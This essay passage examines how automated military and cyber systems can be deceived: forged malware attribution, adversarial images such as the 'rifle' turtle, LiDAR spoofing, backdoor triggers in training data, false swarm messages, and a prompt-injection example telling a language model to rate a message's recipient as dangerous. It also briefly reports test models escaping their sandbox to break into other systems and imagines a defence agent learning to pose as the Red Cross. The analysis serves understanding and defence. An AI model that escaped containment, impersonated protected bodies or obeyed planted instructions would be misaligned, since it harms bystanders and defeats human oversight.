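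In both accounts, the researchers settled the question by comparing the hidden record with the program it was supposed to describe. The record listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft programming package from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. Someone had copied the record from Lazarus's malware. The researchers also found another copy of the malware that had a genuine record. That copy was apparently made less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels, and they suspected that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake.

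Exposing the forgery weakened the case against Lazarus but did not show who was guilty. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The Japan Times (2018) quoted the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, is "getting impossible". He was exaggerating, since his colleagues had just ruled out a major clue, but they had relied on the forgers' carelessness. A forged record that matched the rest of the program would have been much harder to expose.

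### Would an automatic system have caught it?

The evidence that exposed the forgery was in the malware from the start, so in principle software could have found it in seconds. But someone would have had to think to check for it, and Kaspersky said that as far as it knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence to attribute an attack before. A program that only compared the code with known malware would have found a perfect match. Today's AI models could probably check such a record against the surrounding code quickly and without specific instructions, but a forger could also use them to look for inconsistencies before releasing the malware.

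Kaspersky had access to an affected server in a Pyeongchang hotel, and its researchers asked whether Lazarus had a reason to attack the Games. The site visit would be harder to automate. A system like MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have had mainly traffic patterns to work from, and it could have acted before investigators obtained any of the other evidence.

A counterattack may not need to be as fast as a block, which has to stop the malware before it reaches its target. According to Zetter, the argument for striking back was that an attacker could alter the malware to get past the block next time, so a counterattack would do more to prevent future attacks. It would usually still do so after a delay of a few hours or days. An automatic block could give people time to investigate before anyone retaliates, although an attacker who keeps changing methods might get through in the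 meantime.

### From a disabled computer to a death

Suppose a counterattack disables a hospital's main server. Doctors lose access to records and test results, the laboratory has to send results on paper, and ambulances may go to a hospital further away. For most patients this means a delay, but a delay can kill someone who is bleeding heavily or having a stroke. Whoever faked the traffic can cause this harm without knowing anything about the patients or the hospital's equipment.

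Hospitals have suffered this kind of harm from ordinary criminals. In June 2024 hackers attacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, the NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. A counterattack that disabled the same computers could have had the same effect, though in this case nobody had framed Synnovis or retaliated against it.

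A counterattack can also do damage well beyond the computer it hits. Zetter warned that before firing back, the United States would need to know which services depended on the target. She cited the example of Microsoft, which disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains when it tried to shut down two botnets, or networks of hijacked computers.

Zetter and Schneier both warn about retaliating against the wrong computer, but neither reports a death from it. If there had been one, the public might not know. Snowden told Bamford he had heard from an intelligence officer that in 2012 NSA hackers tried to install spying software on an important router at a Syrian internet provider and accidentally disabled it, cutting the whole country off from the internet. According to Reason, people assumed that the Syrian government or its supporters were responsible. If Snowden's account is true, the NSA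 caused the outage and nobody publicly blamed it for two years.

### Defence software that pretends to be the Red Cross

A deceiver can make a hospital look like an attacker. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, consider the reverse, in which a military network makes itself look like a humanitarian organisation without any human having the idea. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.)

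They imagine a cyber-defence agent, software that detects attacks on a network and chooses how to respond. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and learns which ones keep successful attacks to a minimum. The agent may learn from past records that hackers attack the ICRC's systems less often than others. It may also be able to set up decoys, a standard defensive tool. If disguising its network as the ICRC's reduces attacks, the agent will do so.

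Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible, but they describe no case or experiment where it has happened. The trick would work only against opponents who respect the Red Cross, and many criminals attack hospitals anyway. But a law-abiding opponent who discovered the deception would have less reason to trust the next network that identified itself as a hospital's. If an automatic counterattack system spared every computer that looked like a hospital's, attackers would imitate hospitals, but if it ignored such signs, it could hit real ones.

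The law of war forbids misuse of the Red Cross emblem even if nobody intended or foresaw it, so Kwik and Wiese think a military would break the law if its agent misused the emblem. They think the military could probably let the agent pose as an ordinary civilian network if the disguise was purely for defence. They recommend training agents not to imitate particular identities and giving protected organisations digital emblems that are hard to forge.

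### How far has automatic counterattack gone?

AI has made a system like MonsterMind much easier to build. Just Security reported that leading AI models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. In August 2026, Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cited press reports that the AI company Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive operations.

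AI agents have also attacked bystanders without being deceived. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems while pursuing a narrow test task. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone.

Official US policy is more cautious than MonsterMind, at least on paper. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), ordered a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The programme's two directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, consider this closer to defence contracting than to letting companies retaliate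 as they please. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that in mid-October the government was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

The memorandum encourages automation "wherever appropriate", and Just Security notes that it does not exclude operations by AI agents. A person would still have to approve each operation, but an agent could then choose many of the steps itself. Cooper and Chertoff warn that any agent that evaded human oversight would be acting outside the government's supervision.

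The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, though the memorandum doesn't say whether a more senior official could. This safeguard depends on the directors knowing whose computer they are targeting. If false evidence convinces them that a hospital's server belongs to a criminal gang, disabling it will not seem likely to kill anyone. Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A state that passed its hackers off as criminals could therefore cause the United States to attack them under a programme meant for gangs.

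## How can a learned classifier be made to see a threat that is not there?

A false return address or a borrowed phone puts a false fact into the data, whereas an adversarial input such as the toy turtle makes the classifier misread accurate data. People can also deceive a system by sending false signals to its sensors, tampering with its training data, or writing misleading text if it reads documents.

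A deceiver may want to hide an object, cause any error, or make the classifier label a harmless person or object a "threat". Only the last directly makes a weapon target a bystander. In most published experiments, success means hiding something or causing any wrong label, so a high success rate may be weak evidence of this danger.

### How small changes add up

The simplest learned classifier is linear. It multiplies each input, such as the brightness of one pixel, by a number called a weight, adds up the results to get a "threat" score, and compares that score with a threshold. Training sets the weights. Brightening a pixel raises the score if the pixel's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

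Take a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives the classifier 10,000 inputs, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size, ignoring their plus and minus signs, and the classifier labels anything that scores above zero as a threat. A picture of a farmer scores −0.5, so the classifier labels him harmless. A deceiver then changes every pixel by 0.01, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. Each change adds an average of 0.0001 to the score, and there are 10,000 of them:

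10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The farmer's score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the classifier now labels him a threat. Someone comparing the two pictures would probably notice no difference, because each pixel's brightness has changed by less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The change in the score equals the change per input times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. With a million pixels and weights of the same size, the same faint change would move the score by 100. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, also gives the large number of inputs as a potential cause of the problem, and shows that small changes are enough when the original score is already close to the threshold. A deployer who lowers the threshold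 to avoid missing attackers therefore makes it easier to trick the classifier into seeing a threat.

The changes must go in the right direction. If the deceiver brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 instead of 1.0. Camera noise is closer to this random case, so a classifier can pass tests with poor-quality images and still be easy to deceive.

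Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on altered ones. The alterations changed pixel brightness by a quarter of its full range, which was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

### Does the arithmetic hold for deep networks?

Modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of weighted sums, with simple non-linear steps between them. The effect of one pixel on the final score depends on the other pixels, so no single list of pixel weights describes the network.

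Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness anyway, because engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. For any one image, an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how its score would respond to a slight change in each pixel, then treat those responses as if they were the weights of a linear model. One deep network mislabelled 89% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 98%.

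But the shortcut can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Many deep networks divide the possible inputs into regions and are linear only within each one. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The network's score therefore doesn't rise at one steady rate, as the farmer's did. It may mostly rise, but at a rate that changes from region to region, and then nobody can calculate the total with one multiplication.

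The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* found no consensus among researchers on the cause. In deep networks too, many changes that are each too small to notice can together alter the label, but the number of inputs and the size of the weights don't predict how large those changes must be.

An attacker can also choose which wrong label a deep network gives. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that made a handwriting-recognition network mistake digits for other digits the researchers had chosen. The attack succeeded in 97% of attempts and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. The researchers knew the network's design and all its weights, and could feed altered images straight into it.

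### The turtle

Someone trying to deceive a weapon's camera can usually change only the object in front of it, not the pixels it records, and the object's image changes with angle, distance and light. By 2017 several researchers had found that adversarial inputs often stopped working when photographed from a new angle, which suggested that real systems might be safe.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that a physical object can be made to trigger a chosen false label from many viewpoints. They used a printed turtle and picked the label "rifle" at random. Their software searched for a surface pattern that would produce this label on average across many simulated views, which varied in angle, distance, lighting and the accuracy of the printed colours. They then printed the turtle with this pattern and photographed it 100 times from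 a wide range of positions. Google's classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in two. The classifier correctly labelled an ordinary printed turtle.

A baseball designed to pass for an espresso fooled the classifier in 59 of 100 photographs. In simulations of 200 combinations of object and label, the average success rate was 83%, but it varied widely.

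After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Although these counted as failures, some would still have suited a deceiver, because "revolver" or "assault rifle" could also trigger a sentry gun that fires at anyone carrying a firearm.

The experiment is now nine years old. Its classifier dated from 2015 and labelled only 78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and the researchers had full access to it. A sentry gun's camera would also capture a whole villager from much further away, so a toy would fill only a small part of the image.

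Later researchers found that they could change how a classifier labels a scene by adding a large enough printed sticker, called an adversarial patch, instead of covering a whole object with a pattern. Others extended the idea to object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as label them.

### Testing the idea on military systems

In 2022 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues of whether such tricks would work in a war. It first examines how much the deceiver needs to know. Someone who cannot obtain the deployer's classifier can train a substitute, design altered images that fool the substitute, and hope they also fool the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary images correctly.

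| What the deceiver knows about the classifier | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| Neither its training data nor its design | 18% |
| Its design | 15% |
| Its training data | 16% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Everything, including its weights | 8% |

Secrecy gave the deployer little protection here, but the classifier was simple, the images were tiny, and the researchers altered them digitally. They also counted every kind of error.

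The deception was much less effective outdoors. The researchers put printed patches on a Jeep and drove it around a desert property while a drone filmed from above. The patches were meant to stop detection software from finding the Jeep, and had cut detection almost to zero when the researchers inserted them digitally into images. On the real Jeep, their effect depended heavily on the drone's height, and above about 100 feet (30 metres) they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work at realistic military distances.

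The researchers concluded that adversarial inputs designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They left decoys and false positives for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, so the conclusion does not cover false threats. The field test accidentally produced one false detection, when patches made the software report the single Jeep as two objects.

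RAND's point about distance applies to false threats as well, because a camera that can't make out the pattern can't be fooled by it. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a patch that hid a vehicle from the software in 99% of video frames would still let it detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The same arithmetic would help someone trying to create a false threat, because a pattern that worked in only 1% of frames would produce a false detection about every 3.3 seconds. This could be enough to trigger a weapon that reacts to a single frame, but not one that needs the same label many times in a row.

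The closest the study came to forcing a "threat" label was an attack on transcription software. The researchers altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so slightly that it sounded the same, but the software transcribed it as "continue forward". Such an error could cause an intelligence system that searches transcripts for hostile phrases to flag an innocent caller. But the attack failed when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. They noted that newer attacks on voice-identification software had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of tests, although researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

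### False objects made of laser light

Much of the public evidence about false sensor signals comes from research on self-driving cars. Many of these cars use LiDAR, a sensor that sends out short pulses of laser light and calculates distance from how long each reflection takes to return. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points, which a detector searches for shapes such as cars and pedestrians. A deceiver can add points where there is nothing by shining light that the sensor registers as reflections.

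Earlier researchers had worked with a single older sensor model and assumed that a deceiver could control the false points well. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on nine real sensors in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. It held for the older model but failed for all eight newer ones.

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists two security features in newer sensors. Some sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot easily predict when a false reflection should arrive. Others mark their pulses with a "fingerprint" and can reject light that lacks it. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that takes the second idea further. In a proof-of-concept test on measured sensor data, the chip's fingerprint check protected 73% of the points during a spoofing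 attack, while no points were protected without it.

Researchers who study these attacks differ on how serious the remaining threat is. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated attacks for testing detectors, treats it as practical and cites earlier work that added thousands of false points per frame. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a new way of adding false points but acknowledges that the method may have limited effect on sensors with random timing or marked pulses. The severity of the threat probably depends on which sensor a vehicle carries.

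Newer lidar sensors are easier to blind than to trick into seeing an object the attacker has chosen. Flooding a sensor with laser light can make a detector miss pedestrians, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that randomizing the timing of the sensor's pulses or fingerprinting them does not reliably prevent this. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) explains that researchers who study automated driving consider hiding a real object more dangerous than adding a false one, because the car may hit the hidden object.

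### When two sensors agree on something false

Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras, partly so that one sensor can expose an error in the other. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens when the same false object appears in both. They added a false car to 200 street scenes and a false pedestrian to another 200, in matching positions in the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. The detection software reported the false object in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5%), 176 with cars and 166 with pedestrians.

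Khan and Hasan did this entirely with recorded data, using no lasers and no moving vehicle. They edited the recordings to contain what they assumed a successful attack would produce, and took the false objects from real cars and pedestrians in other recorded scenes. A detector that recognises real cars ought to recognise good copies of them, so the high success rate is not very surprising.

It would be harder to produce such copies in two sensors at once, from the roadside, while the vehicle moves and sunlight interferes. Khan and Hasan left this for future work. Tests on real sensors by Sato and colleagues suggest that the LiDAR copy would be difficult to produce in most newer models.

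To cause harm, a false detection also has to change what the machine does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and stressed that fooling one component does not guarantee physical harm. They judged it difficult to make a false object appear close enough to a modern car to make it brake hard. A more distant false object that seemed to be moving into the car's path was more feasible, because the car's software would predict a collision. A gun at a checkpoint that estimates where vehicles are heading could be vulnerable to the same error.

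Driving detectors use labels such as "car" and "pedestrian", so none of this shows a false "threat". In Kwik's story, each villager was carrying the object that the guns misclassified as a rifle. A phantom appears where nobody is standing, so a weapon that fired at one would instead endanger the people beside or behind it.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar makes detailed images from a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and in all weather, but people need special training to read the images, so armies have good reason to use a classifier. An analyst who can't easily read an image is also less likely to notice when the classifier has labeled it wrongly.

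Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated placing metal reflectors on and around vehicles. With four reflectors in positions chosen by software, the classifier mislabelled an average of 69.1% of the images it had previously got right. When the researchers placed the reflectors largely at random, the figure was 7.4%, so most of the errors depended on where the reflectors were, not just on the bright spots they added to the image.

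In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warped radar images digitally. This changed 78.6% of correct labels on average across eight classifiers, but they acknowledged that doing this physically "remains challenging". According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet published a complete demonstration of any such attack with a real radar in flight.

Both studies counted any wrong label as a success. A tank mistaken for a self-propelled gun would count, even though a weapon might fire at either. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a deceiver could make the classifier mistake a civilian lorry for a tank.

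RAND's researchers also simulated reflectors and found that a detector retrained on similar images could largely learn to ignore them. They were more concerned about transmitters, which can add false information anywhere in a radar image and deceive people as well as software. This kind of deception does not depend on a weakness in learned classifiers, so better classifiers alone would not prevent it.

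### Faults planted during training

The turtle exploited weaknesses the classifier already had, but data poisoning adds new ones. During training, a program processes many labelled examples and adjusts its weights whenever it gets a label wrong. If someone has added pictures of farmers holding hoes and labelled them "armed", the program will learn to label such farmers as armed.

Developers could discover the poisoning by testing the classifier on new pictures with correct labels. But if they took their test pictures from the same poisoned collection, the classifier's answers would match the false labels and it would appear accurate.

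A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose the poisoned examples all contain a yellow triangle and carry the label "threat". The triangle appears nowhere else in the training data, so it predicts the label perfectly. Training a linear classifier with an input for the triangle would give that input a large weight, say 2.0. Without a triangle, the input is zero and doesn't affect the score. When the farmer from the earlier example wears one, his score rises from −0.5 to 1.5. Deep networks can learn the same association, but they may spread it over many weights, where an inspector would have trouble finding it.

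Ordinary tests would not reveal the effect of the triangle, just as earlier missions did not reveal the effect of the red carpet in Kwik's example. A developer may have to find the poisoned examples in the training data, which is hard if there are only a few in a large collection.

*MOBA* (2025) describes a backdoor of this type in LiDAR detectors. Poisoning a small part of the training data made the detector respond to a physical trigger that relies on how a material reflects laser light. Unlike LiDAR spoofing, which requires precisely timed equipment with a clear view of the sensor, this trigger needs no active equipment once the detector is in use. However, the deceiver must already have had access to the training data.

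For someone who wants a weapon to shoot innocent people, a backdoor has a further advantage over a pattern like the turtle's. Making the turtle required a search for a pattern that the classifier would label "rifle", whereas a deceiver who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger and the label in advance. A simple trigger might also remain recognisable at distances where RAND's intricate patches became a blur. Anyone who happened to wear or carry something resembling the trigger would be in danger too.

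### False messages inside a swarm

Drones in a swarm share what they detect, so one drone may act on something its own sensors never recorded. An intruder posing as a member of the swarm could report an enemy position where there is only a farmhouse.

The effect depends on how the swarm combines its members' reports. Suppose nine drones each estimate a 10% chance that the farmhouse is hostile, while the intruder reports 100%. If the swarm averages the ten estimates, the result is 19%, which would probably not be enough for a strike. If it acts on the highest estimate, the intruder alone can trigger a strike.

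Averaging is less reliable when drones pass on one another's estimates without recording each estimate's source. The intruder's report could then reach a drone by several routes and look like several independent sightings.

A swarm's movements can also magnify an error. If a few drones turn towards the farmhouse, others may follow, leaving fewer to monitor other areas.

### Misleading text for a language model

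A decision-support system may use a language model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports or rank people for an analyst to review. A deceiver can influence the model without knowing its weights by writing text that it will process.

The text may just be untrue. Several fake accounts could each describe the same shopkeeper as a weapons smuggler, and the model's summary might present this as agreement between sources. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but a model can process far more material than people have time to check.

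The text may also contain instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and sometimes treats a sentence in a document as an instruction. A message sent to the shopkeeper could include an instruction to rate the recipient as dangerous. Engineers call this prompt injection. Developers mark which text comes from outside and train models to resist such instructions, but neither measure works every time.

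People cannot see the altered pixels in the farmer's picture, but an analyst who opened the original message would probably spot a planted instruction at once. However, the analyst might read only the summary. A false summary may be more convincing than a score alone because it can include reasons, and an analyst with three minutes for each case, like the one in Airwars's story about Christo, may not check them.

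### How much evidence is there for a false "threat"?

The evidence is strongest for hiding objects. Researchers have made real LiDAR sensors fail to detect objects, and RAND's patches interfered with detecting a real Jeep, though only at short range. The radar studies support the broader claim that a deceiver can cause errors, but only in simulated or digital images.

Among these studies, the turtle is the best physical evidence that a deceiver can choose a dangerous label for a harmless object. The classifier labelled the real object, seen through a camera, as a weapon most of the time. But it was a general-purpose image classifier, and the researchers knew everything about it. None of the experiments tested whether a military targeting system would label a harmless person a threat in field conditions, so there is little public evidence that anyone can cause this outside a laboratory.

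The risk may be greater than this suggests, because a military classifier may use very few labels. The turtle's designers had to make an everyday image classifier choose one particular label out of about a thousand. If a system's only labels are "threat" and "civilian", any misclassified civilian is a false threat, so experiments that count all errors are much more relevant. Armies also have good reasons to keep their test results secret. RAND used public voice recordings partly so that it could publish its report.

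Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that ordinary tricks were often cheaper and more effective than adversarial inputs. A toy rifle would probably fool a rifle detector from further away than a patterned turtle, and anyone could make one. But people would see the resemblance too. Villagers might refuse to carry it past armed guards, a supervisor watching the video could make the same mistake as the software, and investigators would quickly understand what had happened. The turtle is worth the extra effort mainly if the deceiver wants the deaths to look like a malfunction.

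RAND's researchers also pointed out that someone who discovers an adversarial input to their software can usually retrain the software to resist it, so an attacker may get to use the input only once. They worried that objects hidden this way could go unnoticed for a long time. A false threat is more likely to be discovered, but perhaps only after an autonomous weapon has shot someone.

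## Have weapons killed the wrong people because of false or confused data?

No public case shows anyone using false data to make a machine-learning targeting system kill civilians. Weapons have killed civilians because their crews or planners relied on confused or outdated data, and people have sent deliberately false signals that drew no fire, but nobody has documented an attack in which such signals led to civilian deaths.

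Machine-learning classifiers have been used in strikes that harmed civilians. In February 2024 the United States bombed sites in Iraq, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Nobody appears to have suggested that an enemy had fooled the software.

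A case of deception could easily stay hidden, because the public often doesn't learn that a strike involved AI. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters attacked a vehicle nearby. The attack killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. As Shabibi (2026) reported in *Maven's dawn*, the AI system Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Outsiders had no reason to ask whether anyone had deceived the software until 2026, when a book by the journalist Katrina Manson made Maven's role public.

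Lisa Ling, who served in the US Air Force's drone surveillance programme, asked in *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* (2024) whether reliance on AI could make some war-crimes investigations impossible. Deception would make them even harder, because a deceiver who wants the deaths to look like a malfunction will keep quiet, and a deployer who discovers the deception may not want other enemies to know that it works. If nobody kept the original sensor data, investigators may have no evidence of the deception.

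There may also be no case of someone fooling a classifier to get civilians killed. Armies kill civilians by mistake even when no one deceives them, and someone who wants to provoke such a mistake can use easier methods, such as giving an informant a false story.

### The airliner that seemed to be diving

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

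The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar data, gives each aircraft a track number and can guide missiles to it. The crew also relied on aircraft transponders, radio devices that answer a signal from a ship or ground station with a code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but a sailor reported a military one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

US Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found no military code in the ship's recordings of the airliner. They thought the sailor had probably left his equipment set to listen at the airport after the airliner had flown on, picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner.

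The track numbers caused more confusion. The *Vincennes* had first numbered the airliner 4474, while another American ship had numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to an American military aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School later argued that when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, he received an accurate report on the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

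The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, yet crew members reported that it was descending and picking up speed. Fogarty's investigators blamed stress. They thought crew members had unconsciously made the data fit an attack after hearing that an F-14 was approaching. Both explanations may be right, since people who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a report that an aircraft is descending.

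Aegis had collected the correct information, so better sensors would not have saved the airliner. The civilian code alone would not have proved the aircraft harmless, because military aircraft can also send civilian codes.

### Aircraft that looked like missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. Patriot told aircraft from missiles using rules written by engineers, based on features such as speed and flight path.

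On 23 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, without enough regard to which ones Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked communication links that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

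On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%, lower than the NSA's best false-positive rate in its search for couriers. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to an aircraft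 that did was higher. The base-rate problem applied here too, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Iran made a comparable mistake on 8 January 2020, when one of its air-defence units shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators said the unit had moved its launcher without properly realigning it, so the system's reading of the airliner's direction was off by more than 100 degrees. This made the departing plane appear to be approaching from another direction. The unit's crew could not reach their commanders and fired without permission.

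### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

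The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence points strongly to an American strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

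The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, but American databases still listed the site as military.

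Most of what is known about the reason comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) summarised their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

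Officials have given different accounts of AI's part in this. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of human error was more likely. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, according to Bloomberg's sources, Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes. US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Palantir's Maven Smart System had cut the time needed to prepare and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

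But other officials said there had been warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true if the platform flagged the intelligence as old but no software detected that the building had become a school.

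Erfan's headline therefore goes too far. Nothing published so far indicates that a classifier labelled the school a naval base. People had labelled the site as military years earlier, and software helped them act on that label quickly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

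The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still had not released them.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone falsified the record. But an outdated record can do the same damage as a falsified one, and this one went uncorrected for years after an analyst noticed the problem. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Maven cannot correct the main databases by itself, so a false entry would remain until a person removed it.

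### Did AI targeting increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

One strike is not enough to tell whether AI makes mistakes more common. In an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, Shabibi looked at American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars records strikes attributed to the United States and the civilian harm reported from each, and the analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

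Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

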